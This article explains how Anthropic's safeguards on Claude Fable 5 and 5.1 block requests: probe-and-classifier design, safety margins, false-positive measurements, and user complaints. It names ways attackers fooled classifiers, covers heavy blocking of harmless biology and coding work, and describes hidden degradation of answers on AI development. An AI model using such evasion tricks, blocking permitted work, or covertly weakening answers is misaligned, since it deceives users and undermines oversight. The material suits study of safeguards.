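# Claude Fable 5.1: how Anthropic reduced false-positive safeguard blocks

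## What did Anthropic announce, and what is a false positive?

Claude Fable 5.1 is a large language model, an AI system that writes text and computer code on request. The American company Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 as the successor to Claude Fable 5, which came out that June. Anthropic runs safeguards on both models, which are systems that detect misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and stop the model from answering. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked a good deal of harmless work, and users complained. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited the complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. But in Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, said his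 users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of these interruptions. Such users can probably switch models more easily than most, so Anthropic would lose them first, but their views may overstate how dissatisfied customers are in general.

In its September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic responded to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It cut the charge for text that the model has already processed, which made typical workloads about 25% cheaper. Since June, Anthropic had required 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models. It now promised business customers a system that stores this data on cloud infrastructure they control. Neither change affects which requests the safeguards block.

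Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards per session, on average, than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. It also said that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they did when Fable 5 launched.

Elsewhere, the announcement describes the 60% figure as a cut in false positives, meaning mistaken blocks. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* and MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* reported it that way, while Axios described it as a cut in interventions, which include justified ones. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked on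 purpose. The 85% figure covers everyday questions but not professional research, and Anthropic had already made that improvement on Fable 5 in August.

### One model, two products

On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards. The two share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1 is on general sale. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in cybersecurity or the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations, initially all in the United States, through what it calls trusted access programs. In September, the program for life scientists had just enrolled its first participants, and the one for security professionals did not yet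 include Mythos.

The split exists because of what the model can do with the safeguards off. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model received a set of crashes from version 147 of the Firefox browser and had to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model on general sale, did so in 131. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox that normally contains hostile code inside a browser. The next version of Firefox had also already fixed the flaws. Still, few human programmers could do the same work. In biology, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

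A company with such a model could keep it from the public. Anthropic did roughly that in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of security teams and software infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was the first model of that class available to everyone. Anthropic sold the full model but blocked its use in dangerous fields. It made the blocks broad because more precise safeguards would have taken longer to build, delaying the release by weeks or months by its estimate.

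The safeguards reduce Fable's performance, and one of Anthropic's benchmark results gives an idea of how much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at the command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have identical weights, so the likely cause of the gap is the safeguards, since a weaker model finished the task where they intervened. The scores are Anthropic's own, as TechSpot points out, but that matters less when comparing two versions of the same model than when comparing rival companies' models. On tests of hacking ability, the safeguards fired so consistently that Anthropic rates Fable 5.1 as nearly identical to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over.

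### Classifiers, fallbacks and false positives

Most of the complaints concern classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check users' requests to Fable and its replies for material in blocked categories. When a classifier finds such material, the safeguards stop Fable from answering. This is called an intervention, whether or not the block was correct. At the June launch, Anthropic reported interventions in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it combines biology students with people who never ask about biology, so it can be low even if some users have a very poor experience.

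In Anthropic's apps, an intervention usually leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request instead of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that replied. Developers who use Fable through the API, which connects it to their own software, get no fallback unless they set one up.

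One false positive involved a multiple-choice school question about natural selection, in which a giraffe population's environment changes to favour the tallest animals. The question couldn't help anyone build a weapon, but Fable 5's classifier blocked it when an outside tester tried it in June 2026 for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Opus 4.8 answered it, along with the 119 other exam questions in the test. The tester used Claude Code from the command line, where the block appeared as an error message about Anthropic's usage policy. A student using the Claude app would have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Switching to a weaker model makes little difference for a question this easy, but it matters more for a doctor with a difficult case.

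The giraffe question is a false positive because the safeguards blocked a request they were not meant to block. The opposite error is a false negative, a request the classifier should have blocked but let through. An example would be Fable answering a question about a step in weapons development that someone had disguised as coursework. Anthropic does not weigh the two errors equally. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes misuse in biology as potentially catastrophic and gives this as the reason the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it knew legitimate users would find this frustrating.

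The line is hard to draw because some knowledge and tasks are dual use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might ask about those components in the same words, and the classifier has little other information to distinguish them. Anthropic's policy is to block much of this material on Fable regardless of who asks.

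Many blocks on honest work are therefore not false positives in Anthropic's sense. If a virologist asks Fable for help with a legitimate experiment and gets Opus instead, the classifier has done what Anthropic built it to do. Anthropic will not count the block as a mistake, though the virologist may well call it one, so even a large fall in the false-positive rate won't necessarily make such blocks less frequent.

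Anthropic's own use of the term also varies. The System Card describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". But Anthropic deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes blocks inside the margin as false positives too. Taken literally, the two usages conflict, because Anthropic intends the classifier to block requests in the margin. They are consistent if a false positive means a block on a request outside the topics Anthropic wants to guard, even when the request falls within the wider range the classifier is tuned to block. On that reading, blocking the student's giraffe question is a false positive, even though Anthropic foresaw blocks of that kind, and blocking the virologist's request is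 correct.

### Blocks and refusals

Fable can also decline a request without any classifier. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and a model with this training sometimes declines harmless ones too, an error known as over-refusal. Fable writes these refusals itself, whereas a classifier is separate from the model and can block a request that the model might have answered well.

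A block by a safety classifier is easy to confuse with a refusal by the model. Anthropic notes that users experience the safety margin as a model refusing reasonable requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise describes the response developers got to a flagged API request as an outright refusal. In the apps, a notice that the model has been switched shows that the classifier flagged the request.

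Anthropic measures over-refusal separately. In its tests for the September release, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Because Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos 5.1, the result reflects the model's training, not how often the classifiers on Fable 5.1 block such requests. The 60% and 85% figures describe classifiers, so users should not expect either improvement to help when Fable itself declines a harmless request.

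### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can retrain them without changing the model. It did so twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, once making the safeguards stricter and once looser. A report that Fable 5 blocked a request is therefore hard to interpret without a date.

- **9 June:** Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company representative acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards might at first block some benign requests.
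- **12 June:** Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, three days after the launch. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from access, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned, a day after the government lifted the controls, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported. It came back with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more ordinary coding work than before.
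- **24 July:** Anthropic released Opus 5, a launch covered by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. From then on, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, biology requests blocked on Fable 5 went to Opus 5 in place of the older Opus 4.8.
- **7 August:** Anthropic announced the retrained biology classifier for Fable 5, the source of the 85% figure.
- **1 September:** Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with the revised cybersecurity safeguards behind the 60% figure.
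- **9 November:** Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents them as one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version.

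## How does the system decide which requests to block?

Suppose a developer pastes a C function into Fable 5.1, explains that the program crashes when someone types a very long password, and asks for a fix. The request is harmless, but it concerns a security flaw, because attackers can sometimes use this kind of crash to take over the program. Anthropic's System Card describes how the cybersecurity safeguards handle such requests.

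### A probe, then a classifier

While Fable processes the developer's message, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network for every token (a word or piece of a word). These activations are intermediate steps towards the reply, and they contain information about the subject of the text. Anthropic runs a probe, a simple formula trained on activations, on all traffic to estimate whether each conversation concerns cybersecurity. A conversation about a recipe would normally get no further checks, but the probe would probably flag the developer's message about the crash.

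The system then passes the flagged conversation to the classifier, which is a language model, and combines the classifier's result with the probe's to decide whether to block. If the conversation passes, Fable answers and the developer never notices the check. If it fails, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

The System Card does not say how the system combines the two verdicts, but Anthropic's researchers have published a formula for an earlier model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scores the conversation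 too. The final score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, where zero means harm is as likely as not and higher numbers mean it is more likely. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, because the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's high one. Fable's weights may be different. Its probe also has a somewhat different task, since the System Card describes it as flagging a subject, whereas Sonnet 4.5's probe looks for harmful content directly.

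In the Sonnet 4.5 system, the checks continue while the model writes, and a block can cut a reply off partway. The classifier reads the reply together with the question, because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. For example, some got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which could fool a classifier that saw only the reply.

Continuous checking risks false positives because one alarm anywhere in a long, harmless reply is enough to stop it. To reduce that risk, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that a single alarming word would not trigger an alarm. They also designed the training to heavily penalise any confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

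### Why the cheap check comes first

The main reason for using a probe is that it adds almost no computation, because Fable has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with two of Google's open models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or over 20,000 times as many.

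In the researchers' tests, a probe alone caught recorded attacks almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either one alone, while blocking ordinary conversations at the same rate.

Because a flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, engineers can let it flag more requests than should be blocked. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for blocking. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, users would have faced about a hundred times as many blocks.

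If the probe misses an attack, the mistake is harder to correct, because the classifier never checks conversations that the probe lets through. An earlier version used a small language model instead of the probe. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their known attacks. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

Fable 5 already had the two-stage design when it launched in June, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*. Users still complained about Fable 5, so introducing that design can't explain why Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives.

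### How Anthropic trains a classifier

Anthropic calls these systems constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. The paper's constitution for chemical weapons blocks conversations about acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. It also allows content about forging an ID card, because this classifier was built to detect only chemical weapons content.

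The researchers then turned the list into training examples:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote questions and answers for each category, on both sides of the line.
2. The researchers filtered out any refusals that had slipped in, then multiplied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. For some versions, another model invented new attacks to add to the collection.
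4. They mixed in ordinary harmless conversations and trained the classifier on the result.
5. They chose the score at which blocking starts. For the chemical-weapons version, they picked the setting that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on public collections of ordinary questions.

Researchers then test the classifier and repeat the cycle to correct its mistakes. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding to the allowed list the harmless topics that the classifier had wrongly blocked, then retraining it. Training on allowed content also helps the classifier catch attacks. When the researchers left out the examples generated from the allowed list, it caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false positives. If a classifier scores harmless questions about fireworks as high as questions about nerve gas, it needs a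 high threshold to avoid blocking the harmless ones, but that threshold also lets more attacks through.

Anthropic went through the same cycle when it rewrote its biology constitution in August 2026. For Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and kept adding attacks from automated systems that search for weaknesses. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out largely on its own, because it sees them as the route to large-scale abuse. Programmers also give Claude Code long tasks, so the classifier has to learn to tell abusive tasks from legitimate ones by their content.

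### What the early versions blocked, and what they cost

The two papers call blocks refusals. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for general use. An improved version, with a longer allowed list, more training data and a recalibrated threshold, refused about 1.74% and also let fewer recorded attacks through. Testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype, so the comparison may overstate how well the improved version resists attacks.

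The version that covered only chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. False positives were much more common on specialist questions. The classifier wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broader and much easier exam-style test. The researchers think larger classifiers would do better on such specialist questions, and in their experiments false positives generally fell as classifier size increased.

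Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 system adds only about 1% to the computation required and reduces refusals of harmless queries by 87%. That reduction is from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% on Sonnet 4.5, but the two figures come from different models and periods, and one counts conversations while the other counts queries. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of real queries, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04% but needed more computation than the final one. The final design needed much less computation and was harder to fool, but it probably reduced false positives by less than the 87% suggests.

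These rates don't apply to Fable. The systems in both papers guard against weapons of mass destruction, which few customers ask about. Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, which overlaps with many programmers' daily work, so how often the safeguards interrupt people depends heavily on which cybersecurity requests Anthropic chooses to block.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic published its classification of cybersecurity requests after Fable 5 returned in July. It trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories, from most to least dangerous.

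| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them; writing exploits; extending a break-in from one computer to others | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
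| Benign use | Debugging; fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

A request about the developer's crashing program could fall into any of these categories. Asking for a fix is benign. Asking whether the rest of the code has similar flaws is probably low-risk dual use. Asking for an exploit that uses the crash to take control of the program is high-risk, and asking to build that exploit into a self-spreading worm is prohibited. All four requests could include the same code and much of the same vocabulary, so a classifier that relied on technical terms would be bad at telling them apart.

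Anthropic sorts requests by whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks. Security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The text of a conversation is weak evidence of either. Better classifiers won't solve this, so Anthropic makes any loosening of its blocks conditional on checks on the user.

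Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but the two can involve much the same steps, so this boundary is also hard to apply. For Fable 5, Anthropic also separated low-risk from high-risk vulnerability discovery by asking whether other widely available models could easily find the same flaw. This is a sensible way to measure how much an attacker gains, but it is hard to judge before anyone has found the flaw, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule that allows searching source code for vulnerabilities.

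Some related topics, including online fraud, cheating in video games and automated ticket buying, fall outside all four categories. Anthropic handles some of these with other classifiers and considers others harmless.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold that Anthropic sets. Anthropic illustrates this threshold as a boundary on a line of requests running from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic places the boundary on the harmless side of the point where dangerous requests begin. The requests between the boundary and that point form the safety margin, which covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

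A wider margin can be very unpopular because it blocks many more harmless requests. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and blocks 1% of the harmless requests (999). With a wider margin, it catches 99 and blocks 5% of the harmless requests (4,995). That is nine more harmful requests blocked and almost 4,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly everyone who notices the change is a legitimate user.

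Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the nine could do. A simple rule is to block a request when the probability that it is harmful, times the damage it would do, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the harm of a mistaken block. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the system should block any request that is more than about 0.1% likely to be harmful. If a more capable model makes a missed attack ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. Anthropic does not publish such a calculation, but its reasoning has the same form.

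Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 "much larger than in any prior launch". According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A missed request could therefore do more damage than with earlier models. At launch, Anthropic also said it chose the larger margin because it wanted to release the model quickly.

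The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak might get a request slightly past the boundary, but if the margin is wide, requests just past the boundary are probably still harmless, and an attacker who wants an exploit has to get much further.

The wide margin also harms security in one way, because it interrupts some defenders. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. A block that delays a repair leaves the flaw open for longer, and a count of intercepted attacks would not include that harm. Anthropic still kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Claude Opus 5, citing Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability.

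### Three ways to cut false positives

Anthropic can reduce false positives by moving the boundary, by training a better classifier or by changing its policy on what to block.

Moving the boundary is the quickest of the three, since it means changing one number, but it is also the only one that necessarily lets more harm through. If the classifier stays the same, a smaller margin means that the system stops blocking some requests and doesn't start blocking any others. Any harmful requests among those it stops blocking now reach Fable, and no newly blocked ones make up for them. There may be very few of these harmful requests, and accepting them may be worthwhile.

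A better classifier gives harmless requests lower scores and harmful ones higher scores, so fewer of the scores overlap. The improved version of the 2025 prototype refused far less traffic than the original while stopping more of the recorded attacks. Moving the boundary alone could not have done both. Better classifiers take longer to build, and retraining can create new weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each new version for types of jailbreak that it handles worse than the old one, even when it seems better overall.

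Improving a classifier and letting more requests through often go together. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, it also let more requests through, explaining that the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. A company can use such an improvement to catch more attacks, interrupt fewer people or do some of both. A fall in false positives does not show which it chose. To tell, outsiders also need to know the recall of the old and new versions, which is the share of harmful requests each catches when tested on the same set.

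A policy change moves a whole activity from the blocked list to the allowed list, so interventions fall even if the classifier is no more accurate than before. If attackers gain little from the activity, or can already get the same help elsewhere, the change may cause no extra harm, and it may help defenders. If Anthropic has misjudged the activity, some attackers will benefit, and Anthropic's own statistics may not show it, because requests that the policy now allows are not counted as misses.

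Anthropic attributes part of the 60% reduction to allowing vulnerability discovery. That part comes from a change in which requests are allowed, so it is not evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

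## Which legitimate requests did Fable 5 block at its June 2026 launch?

At launch, Fable 5 blocked most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said in its 9 June announcement that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer "most requests related to biology and chemistry" for the time being.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and because the new model was much better at real scientific work. The Fable 5 system card describes an experiment in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three teams included specialists in plant disease. The other three had general microbiologists, and two of those beat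 all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a small number, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge, which is useful both to plant scientists and to someone designing such a fungus.

### Why the average was low

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be true even if they blocked nearly all biology requests, because few sessions involve biology. If, hypothetically, 4% of sessions involved biology or chemistry, and the safeguards interrupted all of those and 0.5% of the rest, a biology teacher would be blocked in every session on the subject, but the overall rate would be only 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 0.5%, or about 4.5%.

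Anthropic based its figure on what it called early data, which on launch day probably came from customers who had tried the model in advance. Anthropic named some of these customers in the announcement, including the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose staff have little reason to ask about viruses. If they were typical of the early users, the average for the general public may have been higher.

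Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the testing company got so many refusals through the API, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that it had Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused. Vals AI also calculated scores that counted each refusal as a failure, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares with the originals. Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. The lost points come from questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions.

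### What users reported

Complaints appeared within a day of the launch. Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. One Claude Code user reported that Fable 5 would not help edit a résumé for a job as an application security architect, someone who designs software to withstand attacks. Another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management systems that have no role in research.

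Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a journalist asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and being downgraded to Opus 4.8. When the article came out later that week, Fable answered the same question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the classifier may give different results for the same question. Either way, someone who tried to reproduce a complaint a day or two later could have concluded that the user had made it up.

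Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that in Claude Code the safeguards switched nearly every session to Opus 4.8 on the first message, including one where the whole message was "hello!". The software company Hyrax (2026) adds that this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the fixed text that Claude Code sends with each message, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions.

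That can't be the full explanation, because Claude Code sends much the same instructions for everyone and many users had no such trouble. Something particular to Famulare's setup probably pushed the score over the threshold. It may have been a connected tool whose description mentions diseases. If so, rewording the question would not have helped, and a scientist who works on disease could have lost access to Fable even for tasks unrelated to biology.

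Complaints like these show that some blocks had little to do with what the user was asking for. They can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, because people rarely report requests that worked.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried to measure the false-positive rate. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the broad exam-style test that Anthropic's researchers had used on their own early classifiers. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code process, with a request for only the letter of the right answer. A script recorded whether an answer or a usage-policy error came back. The same script sent the questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

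| Subject | Why the tester included it | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework close to a blocked field | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary coursework close to a blocked field | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Ordinary coursework close to a blocked field | 8 of 15 |
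| Virology | A field the classifiers target | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | A field the classifiers target | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | | **43 of 120** |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so neither they nor the script caused the errors. Fable's safeguards blocked questions whose answers are in ordinary textbooks, including a biology question about what cells do with the energy that electrons release in the electron transport chain, a chemistry question about why infrared spectroscopy helps to work out the structure of organic molecules, and a medical question about how long muscles take to restore their phosphocreatine after hard exercise.

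The tester found an overall false-positive rate of 36%. The safeguards blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%) in the four subjects from the life sciences and chemistry, and none of the 60 questions in the other four subjects. The same classifier would therefore have had a lower overall rate on a test with more mathematics questions.

The tester also emphasises that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, and infers that the classifier could not tell a mention of biology from biological research. The inference is reasonable, since the classifier blocked every school question, but the comparison with virology is weak. Only four of the 30 questions in the two subjects got through, and if the classifier had treated both subjects alike, all four would have been in the same subject about one time in ten by chance.

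With samples of only 15, a result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%, and 0 out of 15 with one as high as about 22%. The tester did not pick the questions at random, used a single client, and measured the classifier at one moment, warning that Anthropic could retune it at any time. The script may also have missed some blocks because it looked for an error message. Famulare's copy of Claude Code switched to Opus without one, and the script would have counted an answer from Opus as an answer from Fable. Still, none of these problems could plausibly explain the gap between 72% and zero.

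A block could affect more than one answer when someone uses Claude Code to run several AI agents at once. The tester warns that an error in one agent can spread to the session that started it and stop the whole job.

### Security work

None of the 15 computer security questions triggered a block, although cybersecurity was one of the main fields the safeguards covered. The questions tested the kind of knowledge a student might need for an exam, while Anthropic had designed its cybersecurity classifiers to stop attacks. In Anthropic's own tests, with the fallback to Opus switched off, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks such as writing exploits.

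The safeguards seem to have caused little trouble at launch for software repair, which is much of what defenders do. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, tested the model for the security company Endor Labs on 200 tasks fixing vulnerabilities in real programs. In one task, the web tool Streamlit repeated part of a requested address in its error pages, which let an attacker insert a malicious script. Fable 5 removed the address from the error messages. Compagna found no refusals or cybersecurity flags in any of the 200 tasks, contrary to what some users had reported. Fable 5's fixes passed the security tests only 19% of the time, but Compagna attributes the middling results partly to runs that hit the 40-minute time limit.

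The result has two weaknesses. Compagna searched the conversations for refusals, blocks and flags, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry. Compagna does not mention checking for such switches, so the test could have missed some. Many of the tasks may also have looked like ordinary programming to the classifier, and in at least one, neither the task description nor the code contained the flaw's public identifier. A professional who pastes in a vulnerability report and asks for help would give the classifier many more signs of security work to detect.

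The blocked résumé fits this explanation. A résumé for a security job probably lists attack techniques and hacking tools close together, even though the user only wants better prose. A request to repair a serious flaw can be written without using those terms. If the classifier relied heavily on wording, it would have rated the résumé as more dangerous than the repair.

The safeguards blocked some programming tasks in June. Vals AI lists the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 among the four benchmarks that refusals affected most. Such blocks became more common in July, when Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

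### Why the measurements differ so much

Several other evaluators published rates for the launch version. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and found that Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and that most of the affected tasks were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic subjects. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, gives a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks that a model carries out largely on its own.

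| Source | What it counted | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Compagna | Repairs of security flaws | 0% |
| Artificial Analysis | Office-type tasks | 2% |
| Anthropic | Sessions of all kinds | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten benchmarks | About 8% |
| *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions, half of them in the life sciences and chemistry | 36% |

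These figures can all be right. Most of the variation probably comes from how much biology and chemistry each test contains. If the classifiers blocked 72% of questions in those fields, as they did with the exam questions, and no others, a test with one such question in eight would have a block rate of 9%. A test of office work might easily have a rate of 2%.

The block rate also depends on what is counted, because a session or long task involves many requests and replies, any of which can set off a classifier. If each step had a 1% chance of being blocked, about a third of 40-step tasks would hit at least one block. Task length may have raised the figure for Agents' Last Exam, but it can't be the main factor everywhere, because the tasks in GDPval-AA are also long and the rate there was very low.

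The rates in the table are a poor guide to how often an individual user was interrupted, because that depended on the subject they worked on. In June, someone who wrote contracts or did mathematics could expect hardly any interruptions, while a medical student could expect them every day.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Until late on 10 June, Fable 5 also had safeguards that users could not see. They covered requests for help developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. Anthropic's examples are building data pipelines for a model's initial training, setting up systems that train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips.

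When a classifier flagged such a request, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. In the original system card, which Claburn quotes, Anthropic listed three methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
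- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** retrains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone.

A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had done badly. Anthropic estimated that the weakening would affect about 0.03% of requests, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Nobody outside the company could check that estimate, because users could not identify which answers had been weakened.

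Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that the developers most willing to break that rule were the ones it most needed to stop. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in slowing down its competitors.

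*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" made it easier to argue that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, warned that the limits would also hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

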